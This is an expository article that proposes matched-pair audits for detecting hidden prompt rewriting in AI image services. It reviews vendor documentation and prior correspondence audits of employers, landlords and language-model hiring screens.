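# Matched-pair audits as a test for undisclosed prompt rewriting in image-generation services

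## How image services change prompts, and what counts as undisclosed

An AI image service turns a written prompt, such as "a doctor talking to a patient", into a picture. The generator, a model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, produces an image that fits the text it is given. Many services pass the prompt through a rewriter first, so the generator may not receive the text the user typed. The rewriter can be a simple rule that adds a few words or a language model that writes a whole new paragraph.

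Rewriting often improves the images, but it can also mislead users who aren't shown the rewritten prompt. They may think a detail came from the generator or from their own words when it came from text the service added.

In a matched-pair audit, researchers send a service many pairs of requests that differ in one chosen respect and compare the results, much as they have sent employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The method could be useful for image services because the prompt rewriter is hidden, which leaves the images as the main evidence of what it does. No one appears to have published such an audit of an image service under that name, so much of what follows is a proposal.

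### From typed text to image

The simplest image services send the prompt straight to the generator and the image straight to the user. Commercial services add checks before and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three of these safeguards. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses requests that fail. A second model then monitors the text and any pictures that go into the image tool, and it can stop the generation. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it. In some OpenAI products, a conversational model also rewords the request before passing it to the image tool, so the second check presumably runs on the reworded text.

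The same prompt, sent twice, normally gives two different images because the generator makes random choices. A number called the seed fixes those choices. In a diffusion model, for instance, it sets the pattern of random noise that the model turns into a picture. The same text, seed, model and settings should therefore produce the same image again. According to Google's *Generate deterministic images*, customers of Imagen, Google's former family of image models, could get the same images by repeating a request with the same seed, but only with the invisible watermark switched off. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* explains that the Gemini models that replaced Imagen always add the watermark, so customers can't repeat images the way Imagen allowed. OpenAI's developer guide lists size, quality, format, compression and background as the image properties a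 customer can set, but not a seed.

Without a seed, an auditor can learn very little from one image. The auditor needs to measure the output distribution, meaning how often the service returns each kind of image across many requests with the same prompt.

A rewriter adds its own randomness. In an example from Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a documentation page for Imagen, an 18-word request is for two images of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, as an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. The response contains two images and two different revised prompts, of roughly 130 and 140 words. One describes a tuxedo and a shadow falling on the surface where the raccoon sits, while the other describes a suit with a black jacket, and a proud posture. The two pictures therefore differ partly because the generator makes random choices and partly because it worked from different texts.

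In symbols, write x for the typed prompt, r for a revised prompt and y for a kind of image. Let R(r | x) be the chance that the rewriter turns x into r, and G(y | r) the chance that the generator draws y when it receives r. Leaving the filters aside, the output distribution is

P(y | x) = Σ R(r | x) × G(y | r),

where the sum runs over all the revised prompts that could result. A service without a rewriter is the special case in which r is always x.

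An outsider can estimate P by sending the prompt many times and counting, but cannot see R and G separately, and different combinations of them can give the same P. Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator shows a woman in 20% of its images for "a doctor" and in all of its images for "a female doctor", and that a rewriter adds the word "female" to 30% of requests. Women will then appear in 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44% of the images. A service with no rewriter, whose generator draws women for 44% of plain "doctor" prompts, would produce the same share. A filter that blocks one kind of image more often than another also shifts the shares among the images that get through.

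Outsiders have a few other clues. Some services explain their refusals. When OpenAI's filters block a request, the error can include the stage (input or output) and a broad category such as violence, though OpenAI does not disclose the classifiers' internal labels and scores. Time and cost can also hint at a rewriter, because one that is itself a language model takes time and money to run. Neither is strong evidence; a slow response, for example, may also come from a safety check or a large image generator.

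### What rewriters are for

The developers of commercial services publish little about how their rewriters work. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu Team's paper on its open-source family of image models, gives a fuller account. The team says people write prompts that are vague or that need some thought before anyone could draw them. Its rewriter is a language model that reasons about what the user wants, then writes an instruction for the generator.

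Some uses of rewriting are hard to object to. If a user asks for a drawing of the result of 7 × 8, the service has to work out that the picture should show 56. Generators miscount objects, so the rewriter expands "five apples" into a description that specifies the apples' positions. If a user asks for "a title" on a poster, the rewriter supplies the wording and placement. Even a short prompt can gain a lot of detail. In one example, the rewriter expands "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" to specify a navy chalkboard background, three vertical sections, a book, a shopping cart and a launching rocket.

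The rewriter also sanitizes unsafe prompts before they reach the generator. To score a rewriter, the team compared images in pairs and divided wins plus ties by losses plus ties, so a score above 1 means an improvement on the baseline. For unsafe prompts the score was below 1. *Boogu-Image-0.1* attributes this to the deliberate sanitizing, which can leave the literal request less well satisfied. Of all the uses on the team's list, disclosure matters most for this one, because the user gets a picture of something other than what they typed.

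The team argues that a good rewriter should act as "a translator, not an enhancer" and leave a clear prompt nearly unchanged. It criticizes rewriters that expand every prompt, because they add invented details to requests that were already clear. This is advice rather than a description of what commercial services do. A rewriter built this way would act only on a trigger, which is a feature of the prompt such as vagueness or an unsafe word, so an auditor who sends only clear and harmless prompts could miss it.

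It is just as easy to infer a rewriter where there is none, because small changes in wording can greatly change a generator's output on their own. The Boogu Team asked in Chinese for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style, with and without the character for "and". The two prompts meant the same thing, but the images were markedly different. According to the team, the shorter prompt contained a fixed four-character idiom that the model had learned as a unit, and the extra character broke it up.

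### The definition, and three grades of disclosure

A service rewrites a prompt when any of its components changes the text before the generator receives it. The rewriting is undisclosed when the user learns neither that it happens nor what text resulted. Both definitions apply to large and small changes, helpful or harmful, whatever the motive.

The fact of rewriting and the text of it are separate pieces of information, and companies often give the first without the second. That makes three grades:

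- The service returns the revised prompt with each image. Users can compare it with what they typed.
- The company announces that it rewrites prompts but withholds the results. Users know that something happened to their words and not what.
- The company says nothing. Only this grade counts as undisclosed rewriting here.

Under this definition, a service "announces" rewriting if the company states it in the product's public documentation, even if few users ever read it. A stricter definition would count only what appears on the screen at the time. That would probably be closer to what ordinary users know, but it would classify rewriting in almost every consumer product as undisclosed, and so would not distinguish companies that publish something from those that publish nothing.

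Disclosure also depends on who the user is. Many people use a generator through another firm's app, built on an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company that runs the generator may return every revised prompt to the app's developer, but if the developer discards them, the person typing gets no disclosure. The grade therefore applies to a service as a particular user reaches it, and the same model can have different grades in different products.

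### What the companies document

OpenAI offers developers two ways to generate images. Its Image API takes a single prompt for the image model. In its Responses API, a general language model handles the conversation and calls the image tool when a picture is needed. OpenAI states that this language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", and the response includes the revised text in a field named revised_prompt.

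The guide's running example is a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. These changes are typical of prompt rewriting, which often resolves ambiguities and adds a mood the user didn't request.

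This belongs in the most open grade, although the revised_prompt field is OpenAI's own account of what went to the image model, and customers can't independently check that it is complete. In at least one case, OpenAI adds text without quoting it. When a customer uses a mask to mark the area of a picture to edit, OpenAI sends the model additional instructions to guide the edit. The guide mentions these instructions in one sentence but doesn't give their wording, which puts them in the middle grade.

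Google used a language model to rewrite prompts for Imagen, and it was on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3. A developer could turn it off by setting the enhancePrompt parameter to false, though Google warned that the images might then be worse and match the prompt less well. The response included the revised text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. The rewriter was also on for longer prompts, but developers couldn't see the revised text, so the service fell into two grades depending on the length of the prompt.

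In Google's web console, the same tool worked differently again. The user clicked a "Help me write" button, read the enhanced prompt, and could edit it before inserting it, so the rewriting was not hidden.

Google has since withdrawn Imagen. On March 24, 2026, Google's *Vertex AI release notes* listed a first group of discontinued Imagen endpoints (the addresses where developers send requests) and advised customers to move before June 30. Google later gave August 17 as the earliest shutdown date for all the remaining models, and *Nano Banana image generation*, its guide to the current Gemini image models, describes Imagen as shut down. The Imagen pages are still useful as a record of how one large company handled disclosure, but they don't show what its current models do with a prompt.

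Venice, a company that offers image models through a web app and an API, leaves rewriting off in its API unless the developer asks for it. When rewriting is on, the API returns the revised prompt in a response header, a line of technical information sent with the image. If the rewriter fails or the service skips it, the generator receives the original prompt and the header is absent. The developer can therefore tell, for each request, whether the prompt was rewritten and what the new version was. The invoice gives a second indication, since Venice charges only for rewrites it applies, at $0.04 each.

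Venice also differs from Google in that it rewrites the prompt once and reuses the result for every image in a request, whereas Google's raccoon request produced a new revised prompt for each image. Images from a single Venice request therefore share the same revised prompt, and the differences among them arise later in the process. For repeatable work, Venice advises developers to save the revised prompt, resend it with the rewriter off, and fix the seed if they want to compare other settings. An auditor could do the same to keep the prompt constant.

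None of these companies is an example of the lowest grade, and no company's documentation could provide one, because a company that documents its rewriting has disclosed it. A service whose documentation does not mention rewriting may rewrite secretly or not at all, and only outside evidence or a leak can show which. Because the open services make their revised prompts available, an auditor could run the test on them first to find out whether it detects rewriting that is known to be there.

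### Cases at the edge of the definition

A company that wants its pictures of doctors to include a wider mix of people can have a rewriter slip words such as "female" or "Asian" into some prompts, as users suspected OpenAI's DALL-E 2 of doing in 2022 and Google's Gemini in 2024. It can also train the generator differently and leave the prompts alone. Developers routinely tune their models, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* notes that some models lean toward photorealism and others toward illustration, so they respond differently to the same prompt by default.

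Only the first method is rewriting, because it changes the text of the prompt. The distinction matters even though users are equally unaware of both methods and, as the doctor example showed, both can produce pictures in the same proportions. Users chose their words, and a service that replaces them overrides that choice. The service also has a revised prompt it could show them, whereas a trained tendency is spread across the numbers in a model and has no text to show.

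Refusing a request is not rewriting, because the prompt is unchanged and the user knows that no image came. Cases where a service neither refuses nor complies are harder to classify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" trained to transform a harmful request into a safe one. OpenAI tested it and the ordinary mode with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. Before filters removed any images, an automated grader judged that 22.0% of those from the ordinary mode (685 of 3,112) broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode (464 of 6,944). OpenAI attributes the difference to the transformation.

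This practice counts as rewriting under the definition if a reasoning model writes a milder request and passes it to the model that draws the image, but not if the drawing model produces a milder image from the original request. OpenAI announces the practice but doesn't say which of these happens.

Results for the later Images 2.5 show how hard it is to tell from the outcome whether a request was changed. In a similar test of its more precise version, 77.0% of the hostile prompts produced a safe image, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that the filters missed. OpenAI does not say how many of the safe images came from a changed request. Some may have been safe because the prompt was not very effective at eliciting unsafe content.

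Imagen could detect prompts in certain languages, including Hindi and Korean, and translate them into English. The generator then received text the user had not typed, so even a faithful translation is rewriting. Google describes this in *Set text prompt language*, but the sample response on that page contains only the image and its file type, not the translated prompt, so this is the middle grade of disclosure.

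Translation can change what a prompt asks for. German has separate words for a male and a female doctor, so a translator that turns "Ärztin" into "doctor" drops the woman from the request without adding any suspicious words. It was also not always clear when Imagen translated. Google states in one place that Imagen detects the language if the developer doesn't specify one, and in another that it defaults to English. If the language was not on the supported list, the service used the text verbatim and returned no error. Anyone comparing the same request in two languages would have been comparing a translated prompt with an untranslated one, possibly without knowing it.

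Choosing a model or image settings based on the prompt is not rewriting, because the prompt's text stays the same. The Boogu system estimates how difficult a prompt is and sends easy ones to a fast model and hard ones to a slower, stronger model. OpenAI's service can choose an image's size, quality and background based on the prompt if the developer leaves those settings on automatic. Users may not notice that the prompt affects the result in these ways.

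**Planning inside the model** is the hardest case, and it is becoming the normal one. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6, available in late 2026, has a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before it renders the picture. Developers can set it to low, medium or high, and the default is high. Google's current Gemini image models have comparable "thinking levels", and Google says the thinking takes place by default, whether or not the developer chooses to view it. In its migration guide, Google suggests replacing standard Imagen 4 with a Gemini model set to its high thinking level. Customers used to have a separate rewriter that they could switch off, but now the model itself does some of the thinking.

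Planning of this sort is not rewriting under the definition, because the generator receives the prompt exactly as typed and forms the plan afterwards. Yet a plan can do everything a revised prompt can, including determining which animal wears the scarf or adding a shopping cart. OpenAI cautions that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes", which is very close to the Boogu Team's complaint about overeager rewriters.

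The definition covers changes to the prompt's text but not the generator's own planning. Every generator has to settle details that the prompt leaves open, and a definition that covered all of that would make every image service a rewriter. Limiting the definition to text avoids this, but an outsider cannot see whether the text was changed inside the product. A service whose language model writes a paragraph for the generator may return the same pictures as one whose generator works out that paragraph for itself. An auditor of GPT-Image-2.6 can set complexity to low to reduce the planning, but OpenAI does not list an "off" level, so some of what looks like a rewriter's work may still be the generator's own.

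## How matched-pair audits work in hiring and housing

Researchers who study discrimination have much the same problem as someone studying an image service from outside. They can see whether an employer invites an applicant to an interview, but not how the employer decided. Statistics on pay and unemployment don't settle whether employers discriminate. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, explain that two workers who look alike in the data may look very different to an employer, who sees things about them that surveys don't record. A racial gap in pay could therefore come from how employers treat people or from those unrecorded differences.

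In a matched-pair audit, researchers invent the applicants, so they know everything the employer can see and can choose the one trait to test. An audit that uses only written applications is called a correspondence audit.

### The procedure

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on hiring in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 is a good guide to what a matched-pair audit involves in practice.

The work starts with building equally good applications. To make résumés that looked real but didn't belong to anyone, the researchers took résumés that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier, removed the names and contact details, and moved them between cities. For example, they turned a Boston résumé into a template for Chicago by replacing its schools and employers with Chicago ones. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group before giving any of them a name,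 so that race couldn't influence the sorting.

Next they chose first names to signal race. They used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect someone with that name to be. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people didn't perceive them that way. The researchers left them out because an audit can only measure reactions to a signal that people notice.

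Auditors then assign the signals to the applications at random. For most job advertisements, the researchers chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each kind a Black name and the other a white name. The four résumés had to differ because an employer would have noticed copies, so an applicant with a white name might have got a call because that résumé suited the job better. Over many advertisements, though, the same résumé goes out sometimes under a Black name and sometimes under a white one, so these differences average out.

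The researchers replied, mostly by fax, to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, office support and customer service jobs in the Sunday editions of two newspapers. They set up a voicemail number for each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality, and matched each message to an application by the names of the applicant and the company. They counted a callback when an employer phoned or emailed to arrange an interview. This measure is crude because it doesn't show who would have got the job or at what wage, but recording it takes little judgment.

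The last step is to compare replies within pairs. In the simplest case, with one Black and one white name in each of n pairs, let b be the number of pairs in which only the white applicant gets a callback, and c the number in which only the Black applicant does. Then

gap = (b − c) / n.

Pairs in which both applicants get the same reply don't count toward b or c. The other pairs are called discordant, and the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes uses only those.

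Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four résumés to an employer, so they compared the results for Black and white applicants at each advertisement. The two groups did equally well at 88% of the advertisements, nearly always because nobody got a call. White applicants did better at 111 advertisements and Black applicants at 46. Because more than a quarter of the unequal results went against the overall pattern, no single advertisement could have been strong evidence of discrimination.

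Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, so an applicant with a white name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. The proportional gap was almost identical in the two cities, and employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated the two groups no more equally than other employers did.

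### Testers and written applications

The older kind of audit sends people to make enquiries, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has used it to test landlords and estate agents about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) covers the fourth round, with more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, two trained people of the same sex and similar age, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, asked about the same recently advertised home. Both presented themselves as clearly able to afford it. Each separately recorded what the agent told them and which homes they saw.

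Minority renters could nearly always get an appointment if their white partner could, and once they met the agent they almost always heard about at least one home. The differences were in how many homes the agent told each partner about.

| Compared with equally qualified white testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
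| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black homebuyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian homebuyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

For Hispanic homebuyers, the overall differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

These results depend heavily on which outcome the audit measures. An audit that counted only appointments would have found almost no discrimination against renters. The testers found it because they also attended the viewings and counted homes.

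Results also varied a lot by chance. In one test, a white man saw a two-bedroom apartment and left with application forms for that and a one-bedroom. A Hispanic tester arrived at the same office two hours later and was told that nothing was available. Although this suggests discrimination, a single test can't rule out that other tenants took the apartments in the meantime. In about half of all paired rental visits, one tester heard about more homes than the other.

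For this reason, Turner and colleagues distinguish two measures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better, or b/n. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better, which gives (b − c)/n. If the white tester does better in 30 of 100 tests and the minority tester in 25, the gross measure is 30% and the net measure is 5 percentage points. Turner and colleagues rely mainly on the net measure because earlier studies suggest that much of the gross measure is random. They describe it as a lower bound, since it also subtracts any cases in which agents deliberately favored the minority tester.

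Human testers bring problems of their own, and Bertrand and Mullainathan give three reasons for replacing them with paper in studies of hiring:

- Two people are never really alike. Researchers match testers on height, weight, dress and dialect, and train them for days, but an employer may still prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to race.
- Testers know what the study is about. In one earlier hiring study, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. Someone who expects bad treatment may act differently in an interview, especially without needing the job.
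- Testers cost a lot, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive the result.

With written applications, researchers can randomly assign either name to the same résumé, and there is no tester whose expectations about the employer could influence the result. Sending thousands of applications also costs little. But the audit ends with the first reply, so someone has to visit in person to find out how many apartments an agent will show.

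Even the housing tests couldn't detect discrimination in how landlords advertised, or in the mortgage and lease negotiations that come after a visit. All the testers posed as well-qualified customers, but Turner and colleagues cite evidence that people with weaker finances face more discrimination. They conclude that their figures probably understate the total amount of discrimination.

The strength of the signal mattered here too. Some coders judged each tester's race from the tester's name and a recording of their voice, and others also saw a photograph. Minority testers whom the coders readily identified as minorities generally received worse treatment than those they took for white, so an audit that signals race weakly can miss an agent's bias.

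### Measuring the gap at a single company

Most of these studies were designed to describe a whole market, so they contacted many employers or landlords a few times each. A few contacts, such as four résumés, reveal very little about any one company. Turner and colleagues contrast this research with enforcement testing, which may test one landlord repeatedly to establish whether that landlord discriminates. An audit of an image service is closer to enforcement testing, because it examines what one company's product does.

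For their 2022 paper *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They left a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice the experiment.

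The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and about 23% of those with Black names, a gap the researchers put at 2.1 percentage points. The gap in the Boston and Chicago study was 3.2 points, but it was much larger relative to the share of applicants contacted, because employers in that study contacted far fewer applicants overall.

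The repeated applications made it possible to estimate a gap for each company. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the gaps at a company's J jobs, where the gap at a job is the contact rate for white names minus the contact rate for Black names. The company's estimated gap D is their average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_J) / J.

A single manager's preferences or an odd week at one store affects only one of these terms, so with 125 jobs it has little influence on D. The spread among the jobs also shows how precise the estimate is. Its squared standard error is

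s² = Σ (d_j − D)² / (J(J − 1)).

Even if all 108 companies had the same true gap, their estimates would differ by chance. To estimate the real differences, Kline and colleagues took the variance of D across companies and subtracted the average s², with a small correction factor. This left a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap. As a check, they compared each company's results across periods and states. The differences between companies persisted, which would not have happened if they were noise.

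The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against applicants with Black names. Their method keeps the expected share of false accusations to 5% or less, so at most about one of the 23 should be a mistake.

Male and female applicants were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gender gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, more than the racial gap did. Some companies favored men and others favored women. These differences cancelled out, so an audit that measured only the overall gap would have missed them. An auditor who pools many kinds of image prompts could miss rewriting in the same way, if the rewriter adds women to some prompts and men to others.

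### What the gap establishes, and what it leaves open

Researchers assign names to applications at random, so a gap in responses larger than chance would produce means that the names changed how employers responded. This conclusion requires no knowledge of the employers, but it doesn't explain why they responded that way.

Economists usually distinguish two explanations for discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, employers dislike a group, or give in to customers or coworkers who do. In statistical discrimination, employers may not dislike anyone, but they can't see everything that matters about an applicant, so they fill in the rest from what they believe about the group's average. An employer who dislikes Black people and an employer who thinks Black applicants are on average less well trained will both pass over Lakisha and call Emily, so their callback records would look the same.

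Researchers can try to separate the explanations by comparing the gap across jobs and employers. If customers' prejudice were the cause, for instance, the gap should be larger in jobs that involve dealing with the public. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no such pattern, but Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in sectors where work involves more social contact. They also found smaller racial gaps at more profitable companies, as a well-known theory of employer prejudice predicts.

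If employers guess badly about Black applicants because they lack information, a strong résumé should help those applicants most, because it replaces the guess with evidence. But in the Boston and Chicago study, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names and only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. Statistical discrimination can still explain this if employers trust Black applicants' credentials less, though many of the credentials were easy to verify, such as a certificate for specific software. Prejudice doesn't explain it well either, since the employer loses more by turning away a better applicant.

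Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers with a large pile of résumés may simply stop reading when they see a Black name, and so never reach the credentials. This would also explain why the gap was about the same in very different occupations. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. They thought it unlikely that employers were aiming for a certain racial mix among interviewees and already had plenty of Black applicants, because the gap was just as large for managerial jobs, where Black applicants are scarce. Economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman suggested that a gap can also arise because unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

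For many purposes, an audit doesn't need to establish why an employer discriminates. Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", because American law generally forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, whether out of dislike or because of a belief about productivity. They are less sure that an audit alone would win a lawsuit, but they think it could help regulators decide which employers to investigate.

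A hiring audit measures unequal treatment directly. Because unequal treatment is itself the wrong, the audit can leave its cause open. An auditor looking for a hidden prompt rewriter most wants to know the cause, since rewriting is only one possible reason for a difference between two sets of images.

### What a name signals

Names can suggest class as well as race. Sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, among others, has studied how distinctively Black and white names differ in the family backgrounds they suggest. If employers take "Latoya" as a sign of a poor upbringing, class may explain some or all of the callback gap.

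Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class, rather than race, explained the difference in callbacks. They used birth records to find the share of babies with each first name whose mothers had finished high school. If class were driving the results, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, the correlation was weak and negative. Among the Black male names, for example, 77% of babies named Rasheed had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 53% of those named Leroy, yet employers called back 3.0% of applicants named Rasheed and 9.4% of those named Leroy.

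This evidence is decent but not conclusive. Each female name had only about 200 applications and each male name about 70, so the rates for individual names are very noisy, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. The test also compares Black names only with other Black names, while the larger difference in mothers' education is between the groups. About 92% of babies with the study's white female names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black female names. An employer who assumed that every distinctively Black name meant a poor background would produce a large racial gap but no pattern within either group.

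Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses to the résumés at random, and applicants from richer neighborhoods got more callbacks. If Black names mainly suggested poverty, a good address should have corrected that impression and helped Black applicants more than white applicants, but it didn't. Kline and colleagues later compared more names across many more applications and could not detect differences in contact rates among first names of the same race and sex. Class may play a part, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

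Legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection. She argues that an experimenter cannot change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same, because what a neighborhood, a school or a way of speaking means to an employer is tied to race in that society. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how an employer would have treated the same person if they were of a different race, because too much of what makes up the person would also have to change.

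Researchers usually answer the objection that an experimenter can't change a person's race by claiming only to measure the effect of a name. An experimenter can change the name on an application, and the effect of doing so is well defined whatever race is. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, their results concern how racially distinctive a name sounds. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, likewise write that their audit of language models identifies the effect of names, not race.

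This reply works for the causal claim, but the experiment doesn't establish that reacting to a Black name amounts to racial discrimination. That requires a separate argument, and researchers who run audits disagree about the legal category. Kline and colleagues regard an employer who responds to the race a name suggests as treating people differently by race. Salinas and colleagues think audits like theirs point to disparate impact, where a practice that isn't explicitly about race disadvantages one group without good reason.

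Image prompts avoid some of this trouble because they are text, so an auditor who swaps one word for another changes exactly what the audit is about. But a word can still carry several associations, as a name does.

### Correspondence audits of language models

Software that screens job applications is in some ways easier to audit than an employer. An auditor can submit the same application twice with only the name changed, and as long as the requests are separate, the first can't affect the second.

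In an early example, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they turned into text. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns, titles and other clues. They then had eight language models rate the applicants from 1 to 5.

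Before relying on the ratings, the researchers checked that the signal had worked by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched what they intended. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With one of the models, the researchers reworded the instructions and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and the pattern held.

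Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other jobs, applicants or tasks. They also point out that an audit of names can miss discrimination. If a system deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants, changing the name would have no effect, and the audit would find no bias. But other details, such as past jobs or a way of speaking, can still reveal an applicant's race or gender. When the researchers removed the obvious clues from the Texas applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

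The choice of signal can also change an audit's result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, from loans to visas. When the prompt stated a person's race, the model favored people who were not white. When only a name suggested race, the effect was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. An audit that used only names could have missed the preference that appeared when the prompt stated race.

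Salinas and colleagues asked models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer someone for a used car. They repeated each prompt 100 times because the answers varied. Names associated with Black people and women generally led to less favorable advice, but adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the car's estimated value, removed the difference in most of the scenarios.

Language models can also write the test applications, which saves work. However, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a model asked to write a second version of a résumé may change the applicant's apparent qualifications along with the intended signal. In their method, a model first writes a neutral résumé, then adds the signal in a separate step, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. If the signal is just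 a name, replacing it automatically is safer because nothing else in the text can change.

The largest of these audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), closely follows the design of Kline and colleagues. The researchers wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each judged all 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screening. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable.

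Five of the fourteen show the range of results. A positive gap favors white names.

| Model | Released | Share of "yes" answers | Pairs where only the white name got a "yes" | Pairs where only the Black name did | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
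| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored white names, by almost exactly the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Nine of the other thirteen models significantly favored Black names (seven after correcting for the number of models tested), and the rest showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the newer models favored women.

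Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably because developers changed how they train models after the initial stage. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the older generation consists of one model. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favored people who were not white in the tests by Tamkin and colleagues, and a later version of GPT-3.5 favored minority applicants in the Texas study. These studies used different tasks, applicants and request wording, any of which could affect the direction of the gap. A model may also behave differently when asked a bare yes-or-no question about a short profile than it would in an employer's actual screening system.

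GPT-oss-120b's gap was close to zero, yet its answers differed within 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. The differences went in each direction about equally often, so they nearly cancelled out in the gap. Some may have had nothing to do with race, since any change of name, or leftover randomness in the model, could tip a close decision. Comparing decisions within pairs of two white names would show how often that happens.

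## What pairs of prompts can and cannot reveal

The hiring audit translates fairly directly to image services. The prompt replaces the job application, and the service replaces the employer. The auditor replaces the callback with a trait coded from the image, such as whether the person in it is a woman, and compares how often that trait appears for each prompt in a pair.

An image service is also easier to audit than an employer, because the auditor only needs an account. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on how much access auditors of AI need, describes a hypothetical test of a firm's hiring that works in the same way. The auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a set of applications, and watch them decide as they normally would.

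A researcher who wants to know whether names affect callbacks can choose the names, but an auditor who wants to know about a rewriter can choose only the words of the prompt, because only the company can switch the rewriter on or off. If two prompts give different images, the auditor learns that the words made a difference. Different words can change an image without a rewriter, so the result doesn't show whether one was involved, just as a hiring audit doesn't show an employer's motive. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) makes the same criticism of every audit that relies only on inputs and outputs, since nobody can use one to study a single component, such as an input filter, apart from the rest of the system.

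Researchers can draw firmer conclusions when they run the generator themselves. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for photographs of a man or a woman doing various jobs. Both images in a pair started from the same seed, so only the gender word could make them differ. The generators nearly always drew the gender in the prompt, but they tended to show men doing the work and women posing for the camera. To find out how much of this gap came from the job, the researchers subtracted the gap that appeared when the prompt mentioned no job. They controlled every step from text to image, so no hidden rewriter could have caused the result.

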